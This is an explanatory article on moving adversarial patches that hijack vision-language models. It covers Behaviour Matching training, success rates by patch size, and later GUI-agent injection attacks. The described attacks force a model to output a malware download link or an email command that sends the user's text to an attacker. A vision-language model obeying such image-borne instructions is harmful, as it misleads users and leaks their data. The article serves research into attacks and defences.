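# Moving adversarial patches that carry high-level visual features, and why defences against small perturbations do not stop them

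## What is a moving adversarial patch, and how does it differ from small pixel noise?

An adversarial patch is a contiguous block of pixels, usually a square, that an attacker inserts into an image to control a computer-vision model's output. The attacker can give the block any colours but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. A moving adversarial patch has to work wherever it is placed in the image, while a stationary patch only has to work at one fixed position. The attacker does not know where a moving patch will end up, so an optimisation program tests it at random positions and adjusts its colours until it works at most of them.

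*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2024) uses "moving" for patches placed at a uniformly random position, redrawn for each image, in both training and testing. The word is slightly misleading, since the patch stays still while the model processes the image. An advertiser faces this kind of uncertainty about where their picture will appear in a screenshot of a web page. A patch animated across the frames of a video is different because its position changes within a single input, along a path the attacker can choose.

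Most research on fooling vision models concerns a different attack, which spreads noise too faint for a person to notice over the whole image. Researchers have built many defences against that noise. How well those defences work against a patch depends partly on how much the two attacks differ, which can be measured.

### Adversarial examples and gradients

Both attacks go back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that adding a perturbation a person could hardly see could make an image classifier give a wrong label. The same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on different data. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. The usual mathematical definition, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) follows, requires that the distance ‖x − x̃‖ between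 a real image x and its altered version x̃ be very small, and that the model give the wrong output on x̃. An image with a patch in it hardly fits this definition because the distance is large, but the patch literature still uses the term.

A computer represents a colour image 224 pixels on a side as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, the red, green and blue intensities of each pixel. Dividing the stored values by 255 puts them between 0 and 1. In ordinary training, a program measures the model's error, called the loss, and calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's parameters. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each colour value. These responses make up the gradient with respect to the image, which the attacker uses to decide whether to raise or lower each value. The calculation needs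 access to the model's parameters, which makes the attack "white-box". A "black-box" attacker doesn't have that access.

The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the loss on the correct answer and ε is a small step. Every colour value moves up or down by exactly ε, whichever increases the loss. In their best-known example, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the classifier GoogLeNet's label.

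Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect of small pixel noise with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. With n input values and weights of average size w, shifting every value by ε in the direction of its weight changes the sum by ε·w·n. Each shift stays small, but the total grows with n. For 150,528 values and an ε of 8/255, the sum moves by about 4,722w. A 60-pixel square patch holds only 10,800 colour values, but each may move by as much as 1, so in the same model the patch can shift the sum by up to 10,800w. Real networks are not linear, and this arithmetic does not predict success rates, but it shows why noise can work without changing any value much and why a patch can work without covering the whole image.

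Stronger attacks use projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps instead of one and brings the image back within the attacker's limit after each step. For faint noise, this correction keeps each pixel value within ε of the original. For a patch, it only keeps the colour values between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a valid image.

### How an image reaches a language model

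The early attacks targeted classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list. Bailey and colleagues attacked a vision-language model, a language model that takes images as well as text. Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides these models into a vision encoder that turns the image into a sequence of vectors, a language model that produces the text, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the vectors.

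Bailey and colleagues used CLIP ViT-L/14 as the encoder in their experiments. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced the CLIP encoders, which were trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), ViT-L/14 performed best among CLIP's image encoders. "ViT" stands for vision transformer, a design by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). "L" means large, and 14 is the side length, in pixels, of the squares into which the model cuts an image. A 224-by-224-pixel image therefore becomes a 16-by-16 grid of 256 squares.

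The cutting saves a great deal of work. A transformer compares every element of its input with every other, and *Features extraction for image identification using computer vision* (2025) puts the cost of doing so pixel by pixel, for an image of this size, at about 2.5 billion comparisons. The 256 squares make only 65,536 pairs. (Papers on vision transformers call these squares "patches" too. They have nothing to do with adversarial patches, and "grid square" is the safer term.)

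Each grid square contains 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. The encoder multiplies them by a learned matrix to get one vector, then adds a learned position embedding, a vector that depends on the square's place in the grid. Layers of self-attention then mix information among all the squares. LLaVA, the vision-language model that Bailey and colleagues attacked, passes the resulting vectors to a language model. The original version, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), uses one more learned matrix to convert each grid vector into a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes image and word vectors in one sequence. Every step has a gradient, so an attacker can calculate how a change to a single pixel affects the probability of a word in the answer.

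The grid matters for a patch that can land anywhere, because the patch's position determines where the grid lines cut it. A 60-pixel patch touches between 25 and 36 grid squares and completely fills only 9 to 16 of them. Shifting it by one pixel changes the alignment, and there are 14 × 14 = 196 possible alignments. The position embeddings also differ from one part of the image to the next. Convolutional networks, the older design, have what Dosovitskiy and colleagues call translation equivariance in every layer, which means that when a pattern shifts in the input, the response to it shifts too. A vision transformer has much less of this built in and must learn the spatial relations between squares from data, so its architecture does not guarantee that a patch that works in one corner will work in another.

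### Three ways to measure a change

Saying that noise is "small" requires a measure of size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use, all members of one family of norms:

- **L0** counts how many entries differ between the two images. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel whose red value alone has changed counts once, the same as a pixel that has changed in all three colours.
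- **L2** is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root. It can stay small when many values change a little.
- **L-infinity** is the largest change to any single colour value. It ignores how many values change.

A norm-bounded attack may change any pixel in the image, provided the chosen norm of the change stays within a set limit. For the L-infinity norm, this limit is the budget ε, usually given in steps of 1/255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each stored colour value change by at most eight levels out of 255. Carlini and Wagner warn that no norm perfectly measures what people perceive as similar. Norms are still a workable stand-in for whether a person would notice the change.

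They give very different results for the two attacks on a 224 × 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1. Bailey and colleagues tested both patch sizes below.

| Change to the image | Pixels altered (L0) | Largest possible L2 | Largest possible L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of up to 8/255 everywhere | 50,176 (100%) | about 12.2 | 0.031 |
| One 60-pixel patch | 3,600 (7.2%) | 103.9 | 1 |
| One 160-pixel patch | 25,600 (51%) | 277.1 | 1 |

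The L2 figures are the largest change per value multiplied by the square root of the number of values: 8/255 × √150,528 for the noise, 1 × √10,800 for the smaller patch and 1 × √76,800 for the larger. The patch figures are upper limits, reached only if every value under the patch changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Over a mid-grey background no value can change by more than 0.5, so the limits fall to about 52 and 139. If a 60-pixel patch of random colours covers a background of random colours, the typical distance is about 42, still more than three times the maximum for the noise. The largest square patch that is certain to stay within an L2 distance of 12.2, whatever its colours and background, is 7 pixels wide, a quarter of one grid square.

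A guarantee of safety for every image within an L2 distance of 12.2 therefore does not cover an image whose 60-pixel patch puts it at a distance of 40 or 100. Only experiments can show whether the defended model fails at those distances.

### The patch operator and the two threat models

Norm-bounded noise is an addition, x′ = x + δ, where δ is the noise. A patch replaces what lies beneath it. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, and later Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, write this with a mask m, a grid of the same size as the image that holds a 1 at every pixel inside the patch and a 0 everywhere else:

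x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The formula returns the original pixel outside the patch, where m is 0, and the attacker's colour δ inside it, where m is 1. To move the patch, the attacker shifts the block of 1s in m and the colours in δ together.

The two formulas belong to two threat models, that is, two sets of assumptions about what an attacker can do.

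| | Norm-bounded noise | Moving patch |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules limit | The size of the change | The area of the change |
| What they leave free | Which pixels change, and how many | Every colour inside the block |
| Who controls location | The attacker, over the whole image | Chance, or somebody else |
| Visibility | Faint or invisible at small budgets | Plain to see |
| What one pattern must cope with | Often a single image | Many positions, and in some studies many images |

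The last row needs qualifying because a single pattern of small pixel noise can also work on many images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) presented single patterns of faint whole-image noise that made classifiers mislabel most natural images, and the patterns transferred well between networks. A moving patch is defined by its ability to work across positions.

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who picks the best position for the patch in each image. An n-pixel square fits into an m-pixel image in (m − n + 1)² ways, so this attacker would have 27,225 positions to choose from with a 60-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image. The maker of a moving patch can't choose the position, so the patch must do well on average across positions. A patch with a high average may still fail in some places, and a model that withstands the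 patch at most random positions may still be fooled by an attacker who picks the worst one for the model. A proof that covers every position, however, also covers random ones. A larger patch has less room to move. A 160-pixel square fits into the same image in 4,225 positions, and in every one of them it covers the same central block of 96 by 96 pixels.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, point out that a visible patch can still go unchallenged, because many systems run without a person checking each input and someone who does notice the patch may take it for a piece of art. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, observe that an attacker who wanted to add whole-image noise to a camera's view would have to alter everything in the scene or break into the system.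 An attacker with a sticker doesn't have to do either. For this reason, Nakagawa and colleagues consider norm limits a poor model of physical attacks, and they find that methods for verifying neural networks still concentrate on these limits.

Some attacks combine features of both models. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) describes noise that is confined to a mask and also meant to be faint, which limits both its area and its magnitude. Brown and colleagues made disguised patches by requiring each patch to stay within ε of a picture they chose, but such a patch can still differ greatly from the part of the image it covers.

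### How patches came to work anywhere

The technique that makes a patch movable began as a repair for faint noise. Early adversarial examples were brittle: a slight change of angle or lighting often undid them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by building the disturbances into the optimisation, a method they named expectation over transformation. The attacker first chooses a distribution T of transformations t, such as rotations, shifts, rescalings and added noise, and then looks for the image x′ that maximises

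E[ log P(target | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ distance between t(x′) and t(x) ]

where E is the average over transformations drawn from T. The first term rewards the attacker's chosen label on the transformed image, and the second, with weight λ, keeps the change hard to see. Nobody can compute the average exactly, so the program draws fresh random transformations at every step, computes the gradient through them and moves the image accordingly.

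Across 1,000 photographs with randomly chosen target labels, the attack made the classifier give the target label under 96.4% of random transformations on average. Athalye and colleagues also 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial texture, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints. They also noted that a wider range of transformations requires a larger perturbation.

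Brown and colleagues took over the averaging and dropped the requirement that the change be small. Their objective is

p̂ = argmax E[ log P(target | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where the operator A transforms the patch p by t and places it on image x at location l, and the average runs over images, locations and transformations together. The result is a patch for any scene. In their demonstration the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table a banana with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker on the table as well, it answered "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also tested patches on 400 random images at random locations for each patch size, and an ordinary picture of a toaster, inserted in the same way, did far worse than the optimised patches. Resemblance to the target was evidently not enough.

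Brown and colleagues concluded that defending only against small perturbations is not enough. Their reasoning is sound, because such defences guarantee nothing against large ones. But they tested five standard networks with no special defences, so their experiments do not show that a patch can fool a model defended against small perturbations.

Karmon and colleagues followed within weeks with smaller patches and the clearest early evidence of what a patch needs to work in different positions. They attacked the classifier Inception v3 with patches of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of a 299-by-299-pixel image, placed near the corners to avoid the main object. They first optimised each patch for one image and one position, and reached the target label with at least 90% confidence in about three quarters of the trials. Shifting one of these patches by a single pixel in any direction restored the original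 label with high confidence. Inception v3 is a convolutional network, so its built-in translation equivariance was evidently not enough to make a patch movable.

Karmon and colleagues then changed the training to draw a random image, from a set of 100, and a random location at every step. On images outside that set, the new patches produced the target label with at least 90% confidence at 83% of positions on average, and removed the original label at 97%. Sharma and colleagues' survey describes LaVAN as lacking robustness to location, which is true only of the earlier patches. The new patches could also use colour values outside the range of a real image, which made the attack more successful. When Karmon and colleagues kept the values between 0 and 1 and put the patches in the bottom right corner of 100 unseen images, the target was the top label in 74.1% of cases, against 89% without the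 restriction.

The two groups disagreed about why patches work. Brown and colleagues believed that a classifier learns to name the most salient item in an image, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by changing patched images in gradient steps until the original label returned, and recording where the changes were concentrated. The 42-pixel window with the most change overlapped the patch in at most 5.4% of cases, so they concluded that the network does not treat the patch as especially salient. A randomly placed window would overlap a corner patch about 2.7% of the time, so the changes were indeed mostly concentrated elsewhere. But the test shows where small changes most easily restore the right label, which may not be where the wrong label came from, so it weakens the salience explanation without refuting it.

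All of these attacks had a more modest goal than later ones. The classifiers assigned each image one of the thousand labels in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and the patch only had to make one of those labels score highest. A vision-language model generates its answer piece by piece, and an attacker who wants that answer to contain a working web address must get every character right.

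## How is a moving patch trained, and how well does it work?

Bailey and colleagues made their moving patches with a procedure they call Behaviour Matching, which optimises an image until a vision-language model gives the attacker's chosen output whatever the user asks. They released the results in 2023 and presented them in 2024 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They used the same procedure, model and target texts for faint noise, stationary patches and moving patches, so their experiments show fairly directly how much harder the attack becomes when the patch moves.

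### Behaviour Matching

The procedure needs a model M with frozen parameters, a set C of user prompts and a behaviour B that assigns a target output to each prompt. In the simplest case, the target is always the same sentence: "Download the guide at malware.com for an interactive tour!" This sentence is unrelated to the prompts, so the image has to override the user's request every time.

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score an image, the program gives the model the image, a prompt and the target text, and records the probability of each target token given the correct tokens before it. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. The least likely target tokens add the most to the loss. For example, a token with a probability of 0.01 adds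 4.6, while one with a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01.

Supplying the correct beginning solves a technical problem. If the model wrote freely, one wrong word would send the rest of the answer in another direction, and the act of picking a token has no gradient. With the target text already in place, the program can calculate how each colour value affects the loss. The attacker then looks for

x̂ = argmin Σ L( M(x, c, B(c)), B(c) )

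where the sum runs over the prompts c in C, and the minimum over all images x that the constraint allows. Projected gradient descent does the searching.

### Adding the random position

A moving patch needs one more average. Let A(p, x, ℓ) be the picture x with the patch p inserted at position ℓ. The objective becomes

p̂ = argmin E[ L( M(A(p, x, ℓ), c, B(c)), B(c) ) ]

where the expectation E runs over prompts and positions, and every position at which the patch fits is equally likely. For a stationary patch, ℓ is a constant and only the prompts vary. This is the averaging that Brown and colleagues used, with a sentence in place of a label and a shift in position as the only transformation.

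The program again estimates the average from random draws. Suppose one example places the patch a rows down and b columns across. The patch pixel in row i and column j sits on image pixel (i + a, j + b) and receives that pixel's gradient. In the next example, the same patch pixel sits somewhere else. Even a one-pixel shift changes how the encoder's grid divides the patch, so a colour change that helps at one offset can hurt at another. Over many steps, the changes that remain are those that help at most positions.

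### Success rates under each constraint

Bailey and colleagues attacked a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, Meta's 13-billion-parameter language model. They took the training prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 instructions, and tested each finished image on 1,000 prompts not used in training. They limited each training run to 12 hours.

When the target was the fixed sentence, an attack succeeded only if the model's whole answer matched it exactly, apart from spaces at either end. A harder target required the model to write a command that sends the attacker an email with the user's own text in the body. The patch could not simply force one memorised string, because part of the correct output changed with every prompt. Extra words in the body were allowed, but a slightly wrong command name counted as a failure.

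| Constraint | Share of the image | Fixed sentence | Copying the user's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise up to 32/255 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Noise up to 16/255 | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Noise up to 8/255 | 100% | 99% | 73% |
| Noise up to 4/255 | 100% | 94% | 80% |
| Noise up to 2/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Stationary patch, 100 pixels | 20% | 100% | 92% |
| Stationary patch, 80 pixels | 13% | 100% | 79% |
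| Stationary patch, 60 pixels | 7% | 95% | 4% |
| Stationary patch, 40 pixels | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving patch, 200 pixels | 80% | 99% | 36% |
| Moving patch, 160 pixels | 51% | 98% | 0% |
| Moving patch, 120 pixels | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| No constraint | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The unaltered photograph scored 0% on both targets.

For the fixed sentence, success rates jump from 0% to above 90% between one setting and the next, probably in part because the output must match the sentence exactly. If a model got each of 15 tokens right 80% of the time, independently, it would produce the full string in only 4% of trials. At 99% per token, it would do so in 86%. A modest improvement in the patch can therefore greatly increase the success rate. Exact matching also counts near misses as failures. When Bailey and colleagues optimised a text prompt instead of an image, it scored only 13.5%, although most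 of the answers contained the target sentence followed by some wrong tokens. The 0% for the 120-pixel moving patch could likewise mean that the patch almost worked or that it did nothing.

The 98% for the 160-pixel patch comes from 1,000 test prompts, each with the patch at a random position. A test of that size covers only about 890 of the 4,225 possible positions, nearly all of them once or twice, so it could easily miss places where the patch regularly fails.

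### The price of mobility

A stationary patch had to cover 7% of the image to force the fixed sentence reliably, and a moving patch had to cover 51%, about seven times the area. Bailey and colleagues tried only a few sizes, so the true ratio could be quite different. The smallest workable patch is between 40 and 60 pixels wide if stationary, and between 120 and 160 if moving. If larger patches always do at least as well as smaller ones, a moving patch has to be two to four times as wide, or 4 to 16 times the area.

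The 120-pixel patch failed because one set of colours had to work at 11,025 positions, not because it had too few pixels. It has four times as many colour values to set as a 60-pixel patch. It also completely covers at least 49 of the encoder's grid squares wherever it lands, while a 60-pixel patch covers 16 at most.

Copying the user's text was harder still. A 200-pixel moving patch scored only 36%, even though it leaves just a fifth of the photograph visible. A stationary patch with a sixth of its area scored more than twice as high. An image with no constraint scored 100%, so an image can make the model copy the text. The difficulty is doing so with a pattern that may shift by up to 24 pixels in each direction.

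These results make the advertising scenario that motivates moving patches less realistic, because an advertiser rarely gets half the screen. A common 300-by-250-pixel web advertisement fills 3.6% of a 1,920-by-1,080 screen, about the same share as the stationary patch that failed.

An attacker who can pick the best position for a patch can apparently make it much smaller and still fool an image classifier on most images. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) moved patches over a 112-by-112 grid of positions and counted the images for which at least one position produced a wrong label. Two 50-pixel patches succeeded on 84% and 94% of images. At 10 pixels, with a twenty-fifth of the area, they still succeeded on 69% and 71%. The test favours small patches, since it allows 12,544 attempts per image and accepts any wrong label. Position also matters in vision-language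 models. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) found that patches were harder to optimise in randomly chosen places than in places to which the model was sensitive.

### Did training find the best patches?

A failed attack shows only that one training recipe did not find a working patch; a working patch may still exist. Bailey and colleagues' results suggest that their recipe can miss better attacks. Every image within 4/255 of the original is also within 8/255 of it, so the best possible attack at 8/255 must be at least as good as the best at 4/255. Yet the copying attack scored 80% at 4/255 and 73% at 8/255, and with 1,000 test prompts, that gap is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of prompts. Training must have missed a better image at 8/255, and it may also have missed a working moving patch at 120 pixels.

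The 12-hour cap makes this more plausible, because training a moving patch is harder and the time limit is the same. Training can take much longer when a patch has to work under more conditions. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) attacked Llama 3.2 Vision, a newer model from Meta, with patches that filled about a seventh of a screenshot and always stayed in the same place. For one prompt and one screenshot, training took 600 steps on a computer desktop and 3,000 on a social media page. When the patch had to work for every combination of 12 prompts and 12 screenshots, training took 20,000 and 28,000 steps respectively, and each step processed eight combinations.

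The same experiments suggest that patches need varied training much more to handle new screenshots than to handle new prompts. After training on a single prompt and screenshot, the patches produced the exact target for 57% to 100% of new prompts, depending on the target and the setting, when the model always chose its most likely token. On new screenshots they scored 0%, even though the patch had not moved. Patches trained on the full set of combinations scored 100% on new prompts and new screenshots together. Moving a patch alters the picture more than changing its surroundings does, so it is not surprising that making a patch work in different positions takes a lot of training.

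The 2023 experiment has other limits. Its patch results come from one model, with a small 224-pixel input, and from three sizes of moving patch. Bailey and colleagues repeated the copying attack from five other photographs and averaged 90%, close to the original 96%, but they used noise of up to 32/255 instead of patches. They also moved the patches without resizing them, although pictures on web pages are usually resized.

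### Patch size in later work

Later attacks have succeeded with far smaller patches, mostly with easier targets. *InfraPatch* (2026) tested grey patches on models adapted to infrared images. A patch covering about 3% of the image made LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA, give the attacker's answer to a yes-or-no question in 100% of trials. When BLIP-2, another vision-language model, had to generate a description, success rose from 77% with a patch covering 3% of the image to 90% at 7%. A yes-or-no answer needs only one correct token, so these figures are weak evidence of how large a patch must be to force a whole sentence.

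Naming an object falls somewhere between the two. Iablochnikov and Rogachev (2024), in *Attacks on multimodal models*, trained patches to make CLIP encoders classify any image as, for example, a cake or Homer Simpson. On one encoder, 64-pixel patches succeeded in 81% and 85% of trials for these two labels, and 32-pixel patches in 49% and 41%. A 64-pixel picture of a real cake succeeded in 18%. They then tested LLaVA-1.5 on only 25 images, with patches at random positions, and reported that its answers generally mentioned the target in about 60% of cases. They inserted the patches before the program rescaled each image, so a 64-pixel patch did not always cover the same share of the image the model received.

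Models that control robots show a similar but much lower size threshold. An attacker who wants a robot to fail doesn't need the model to produce exact text. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), an attack on the robot model OpenVLA had modest success with patches covering up to 1% of the image, but succeeded 77% of the time at 2% and 99% at 5%. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) tested patches on a robot model they weren't made for, and size mattered over a wider range. The robot completed 80% of its tasks with a 3% patch and 21% with a 10% patch.

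Newer models alone have not made patches that target exact text more tolerant of movement. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a patch of 700 by 500 pixels at one fixed place on a web page, for models that operate a computer. The patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials at that place and in none of 96 trials at eight places around it. Karmon and colleagues had seen the same sensitivity to position with classifiers eight years earlier.

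*Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later counterpart to the moving-patch experiment. The attacker uploads a picture, such as a product photo, to a website without knowing where on the page it will appear or what will surround it. The attack succeeds only if the model outputs an exact command to open a malicious address. Unlike a true patch, the picture must stay within 32/255 of the original in every colour value, so the attacker can change each pixel less than Bailey and colleagues allowed.

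Averaged over six simulated websites, the attack succeeded in 50% of tests on LLaVA-1.5-13B, 33% on OS-Atlas-Base-7B, 26% on UI-TARS-7B-DPO and 17% on Qwen2-VL-7B. Zhang and colleagues also tried the method of Aichberger and colleagues with 12 hand-made screenshots for each picture, and it succeeded in only 6% to 11% of tests. One picture among many on a page can thus control a model's exact words without a fixed position, though much less reliably than a patch that fills half the image. The positions followed each website's layout rather than being uniformly random, which probably made the task easier. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the size of the picture, so their results do not show how small a freely moving patch could be.

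Zhang and colleagues' full method generates new web pages throughout training, with the attacker's picture in different places and among different items. When they replaced these pages with a fixed set of 100 real screenshots and kept the picture's size and colour limits the same, the attack's success rate fell from 50% to 34% on LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 33% to 17% on OS-Atlas-Base-7B. A second component, which trains the picture to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the page, added 7 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5-13B and 5 on OS-Atlas-Base-7B. Bailey and colleagues' patches might therefore have needed less area if their training had been longer or more varied.

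## Why do readable words and objects appear in patches that can land anywhere?

Training at random positions also changed what the patches looked like. Adversarial patterns usually look like coloured noise, but Bailey and colleagues could read words from the target sentence in many of their moving patches, including "malware", "guide" and "download". A 200-pixel patch showed a downward arrow, which they thought might stand for downloading, and what looked like the Windows logo. They also saw a creature's face, which has no obvious connection with the target. They found no such features in the stationary patches or in the images trained without a constraint.

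They made these observations by eye. They gave no count of the patches that contained words and did not ask people who had never seen the target sentence to read them. People find letters in a patch more easily when they know which words to expect. Someone is unlikely to see a seven-letter word from the target by accident, so the words are better evidence than the logo or the face.

Bailey and colleagues suggest that a moving patch cannot overfit to specific circuits in the model, meaning parts of the network that happen to react strongly to some pattern in one place, so it must rely on high-level features that the model interprets the same way wherever they are. They call this a hypothesis and did not test it. The mathematics of averaging supports the idea that position-specific patterns disappear, but gives much less support to the idea that words and objects must replace them.

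### What averaging over positions removes

As in expectation over transformation, the program updates a moving patch with the average of its gradients at different positions. Let g(a) be the gradient with respect to the patch's colours when the patch sits at offset a. It can be split into two parts:

g(a) = μ + ξ(a)

Here μ is the average over all offsets, and ξ(a) is how offset a differs from that average. The ξ terms average to zero by definition, so only μ would change the patch if the program could try every position at every step. In practice it tries a small number K of random positions, so the ξ terms don't fully cancel. If the ξ terms at different positions are unrelated, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, while μ stays the same size.

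A one-dimensional toy example shows which patterns this favours. It is an illustration and does not describe any real model. Suppose that the model's sensitivity to brightness along a row of pixels is a sine wave fixed to the image, repeating every λ pixels. Brightening a pixel at a crest helps the attacker, and brightening one at a trough hurts. Each time the patch shifts by a pixel, every patch pixel moves to the next point on the wave. Averaged over N successive shifts, the wave keeps this fraction of its strength:

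|sin(πN/λ)| / (N · |sin(π/λ)|)

| Sensitivity | Strength left after 14 shifts | Strength left after 65 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed to the image, repeating every 4 pixels | 10% | 1.5% |
| Fixed to the image, repeating every 56 pixels | 90% | 13% |
| Moving along with the patch, any period | 100% | 100% |

Fourteen shifts take the patch through one full cycle of the encoder's grid, and a 160-pixel patch has 65 possible offsets in each direction. Averaging over 14 shifts almost erases the fine pattern but hardly changes the coarse one, whose waves are each four grid squares wide. Averaging over 65 shifts also removes 87% of the coarse pattern's strength. The loss of fine detail through averaging therefore only partly explains why moving patches look like pictures.

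The last row drops the assumption that the sensitivity is fixed to the image. If the model reacts to a pattern in the same way wherever the pattern lies, each patch pixel receives the same gradient at every position, and averaging removes nothing. The surviving pattern must therefore be one the model responds to wherever it lies. It does not follow that a person would recognise it too, since a fine, meaningless texture would survive just as well as a word if the model responded to it equally everywhere.

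### Averaged noise becomes smooth

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, applied the same averaging to small pixel noise. They wanted noise made for one classifier to fool others, so they optimised it over copies of the image shifted by up to 10 pixels in each direction. That would take 21 × 21 = 441 gradients per step. They replaced them with a single gradient, calculated on the unshifted image and then blurred:

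Σ w(i,j) · T(−i,−j)[∇J] = W ∗ ∇J

T(−i,−j) moves the gradient back by i and j pixels, w(i,j) is the weight of that shift, and W ∗ means blurring with a kernel made of these weights. With equal weights, this is the calculation in the toy example. The noise became smoother as the kernel grew. The strongest version, made using four undefended classifiers at once, fooled eight defended classifiers 82% of the time on average.

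The smoothness in these results comes from the shortcut, so they don't confirm that averaging over positions produces coarse patterns. The shortcut assumes that the gradient stays in the same place in the frame when the image shifts. Dong and colleagues justify this by the near-invariance of convolutional networks, and they checked that small shifts hardly changed the loss. But if every shifted copy had exactly the same loss, the gradient would shift with the image, and moving it back before averaging would return the original gradient with no blur. Their noise therefore shows what happens when sensitivity is fixed to the frame, but it isn't evidence that sensitivity is fixed this way. Dong and colleagues also reported no words or objects in the noise, although a limit of 16/255 leaves little room for any.

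### How vision transformers respond to shifts

The averaging argument matters only if the position-specific part of the gradient is large, and in vision transformers it seems to be very large. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) attacked DeiT-small, a transformer that cuts images into 16-pixel squares. They optimised each patch for one image, where it covered exactly one square, and the patches changed the model's correct label in 61.5% of cases. The success rate fell to about 0.3% when they shifted the finished patches by one pixel, and to about 8% when they shifted them by 16 pixels, which lined each patch up with the next square.

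Alignment with the grid thus made an almost thirtyfold difference, yet even a perfectly aligned patch lost most of its effect when it moved one square over. Something else about position must also matter, such as the position embedding or the part of the picture the patch covers. Convolutional networks have no such grid, but Karmon and colleagues had found that patches for them are also sensitive to being moved. On ResNet-50, one such network, the patches succeeded less than 0.5% of the time after every shift that Gu and colleagues tried.

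A patch can be optimised to succeed at any alignment with the grid, but it then fails at other alignments. When Gu and colleagues optimised each patch at a random place, ignoring the grid, the patches still succeeded 47.9% of the time. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, used a stronger attack that tried many positions and kept the most promising. It reduced DeiT-small's accuracy to 0% both with aligned patches and with patches centred on the corners where four grid squares meet. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found a similar effect in the gradients of vision transformers, where those from two overlapping crops of an image are nearly unrelated.

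Ordinary image content is much steadier when the image shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the frame of a photograph slightly, as if turning the camera, and measured how open-CLIP, a public re-creation of CLIP, responded. After a one-pixel shift, the model gave the object the same class 94% of the time. They also used the model's output vector to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, and this match stayed the same 82% of the time. After a 9-pixel shift, the figures were 91% and 70%. The object's class survives a shift better than the finer detail in the vector, as the position hypothesis requires. But the matching test is also stricter, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two almost equally similar pictures.

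Vision-language models show the same broad stability. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels and asked the same questions again. At least one shift changed the answer for 11% of images on LLaVA-1.5-7B and for 24% on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the least stable of the open models. Across all shifted copies, only 4% to 8% of answers changed.

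The grid has a small effect on ordinary images. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) averaged the output of a model built on the DINOv3 encoder over four grid offsets, which raised its score for labelling every pixel in street scenes from 52.9 to 53.5 out of 100. So a one-pixel shift that ruins an optimised patch makes little difference to a photograph. If training at random positions removes whatever depends on exact position, it plausibly leaves the kinds of content that photographs contain.

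### Pictures made by optimisation

Researchers who study what neural networks have learned met the same problem when they optimised an image to excite a chosen part of a network, hoping to see what that part detects. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that plain optimisation gives an image full of noise and meaningless fine patterns, which seem closely related to adversarial examples. Randomly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each step suppresses the noise and makes the results easier to recognise, and even small changes help. Moving-patch training uses the same method for a different goal.

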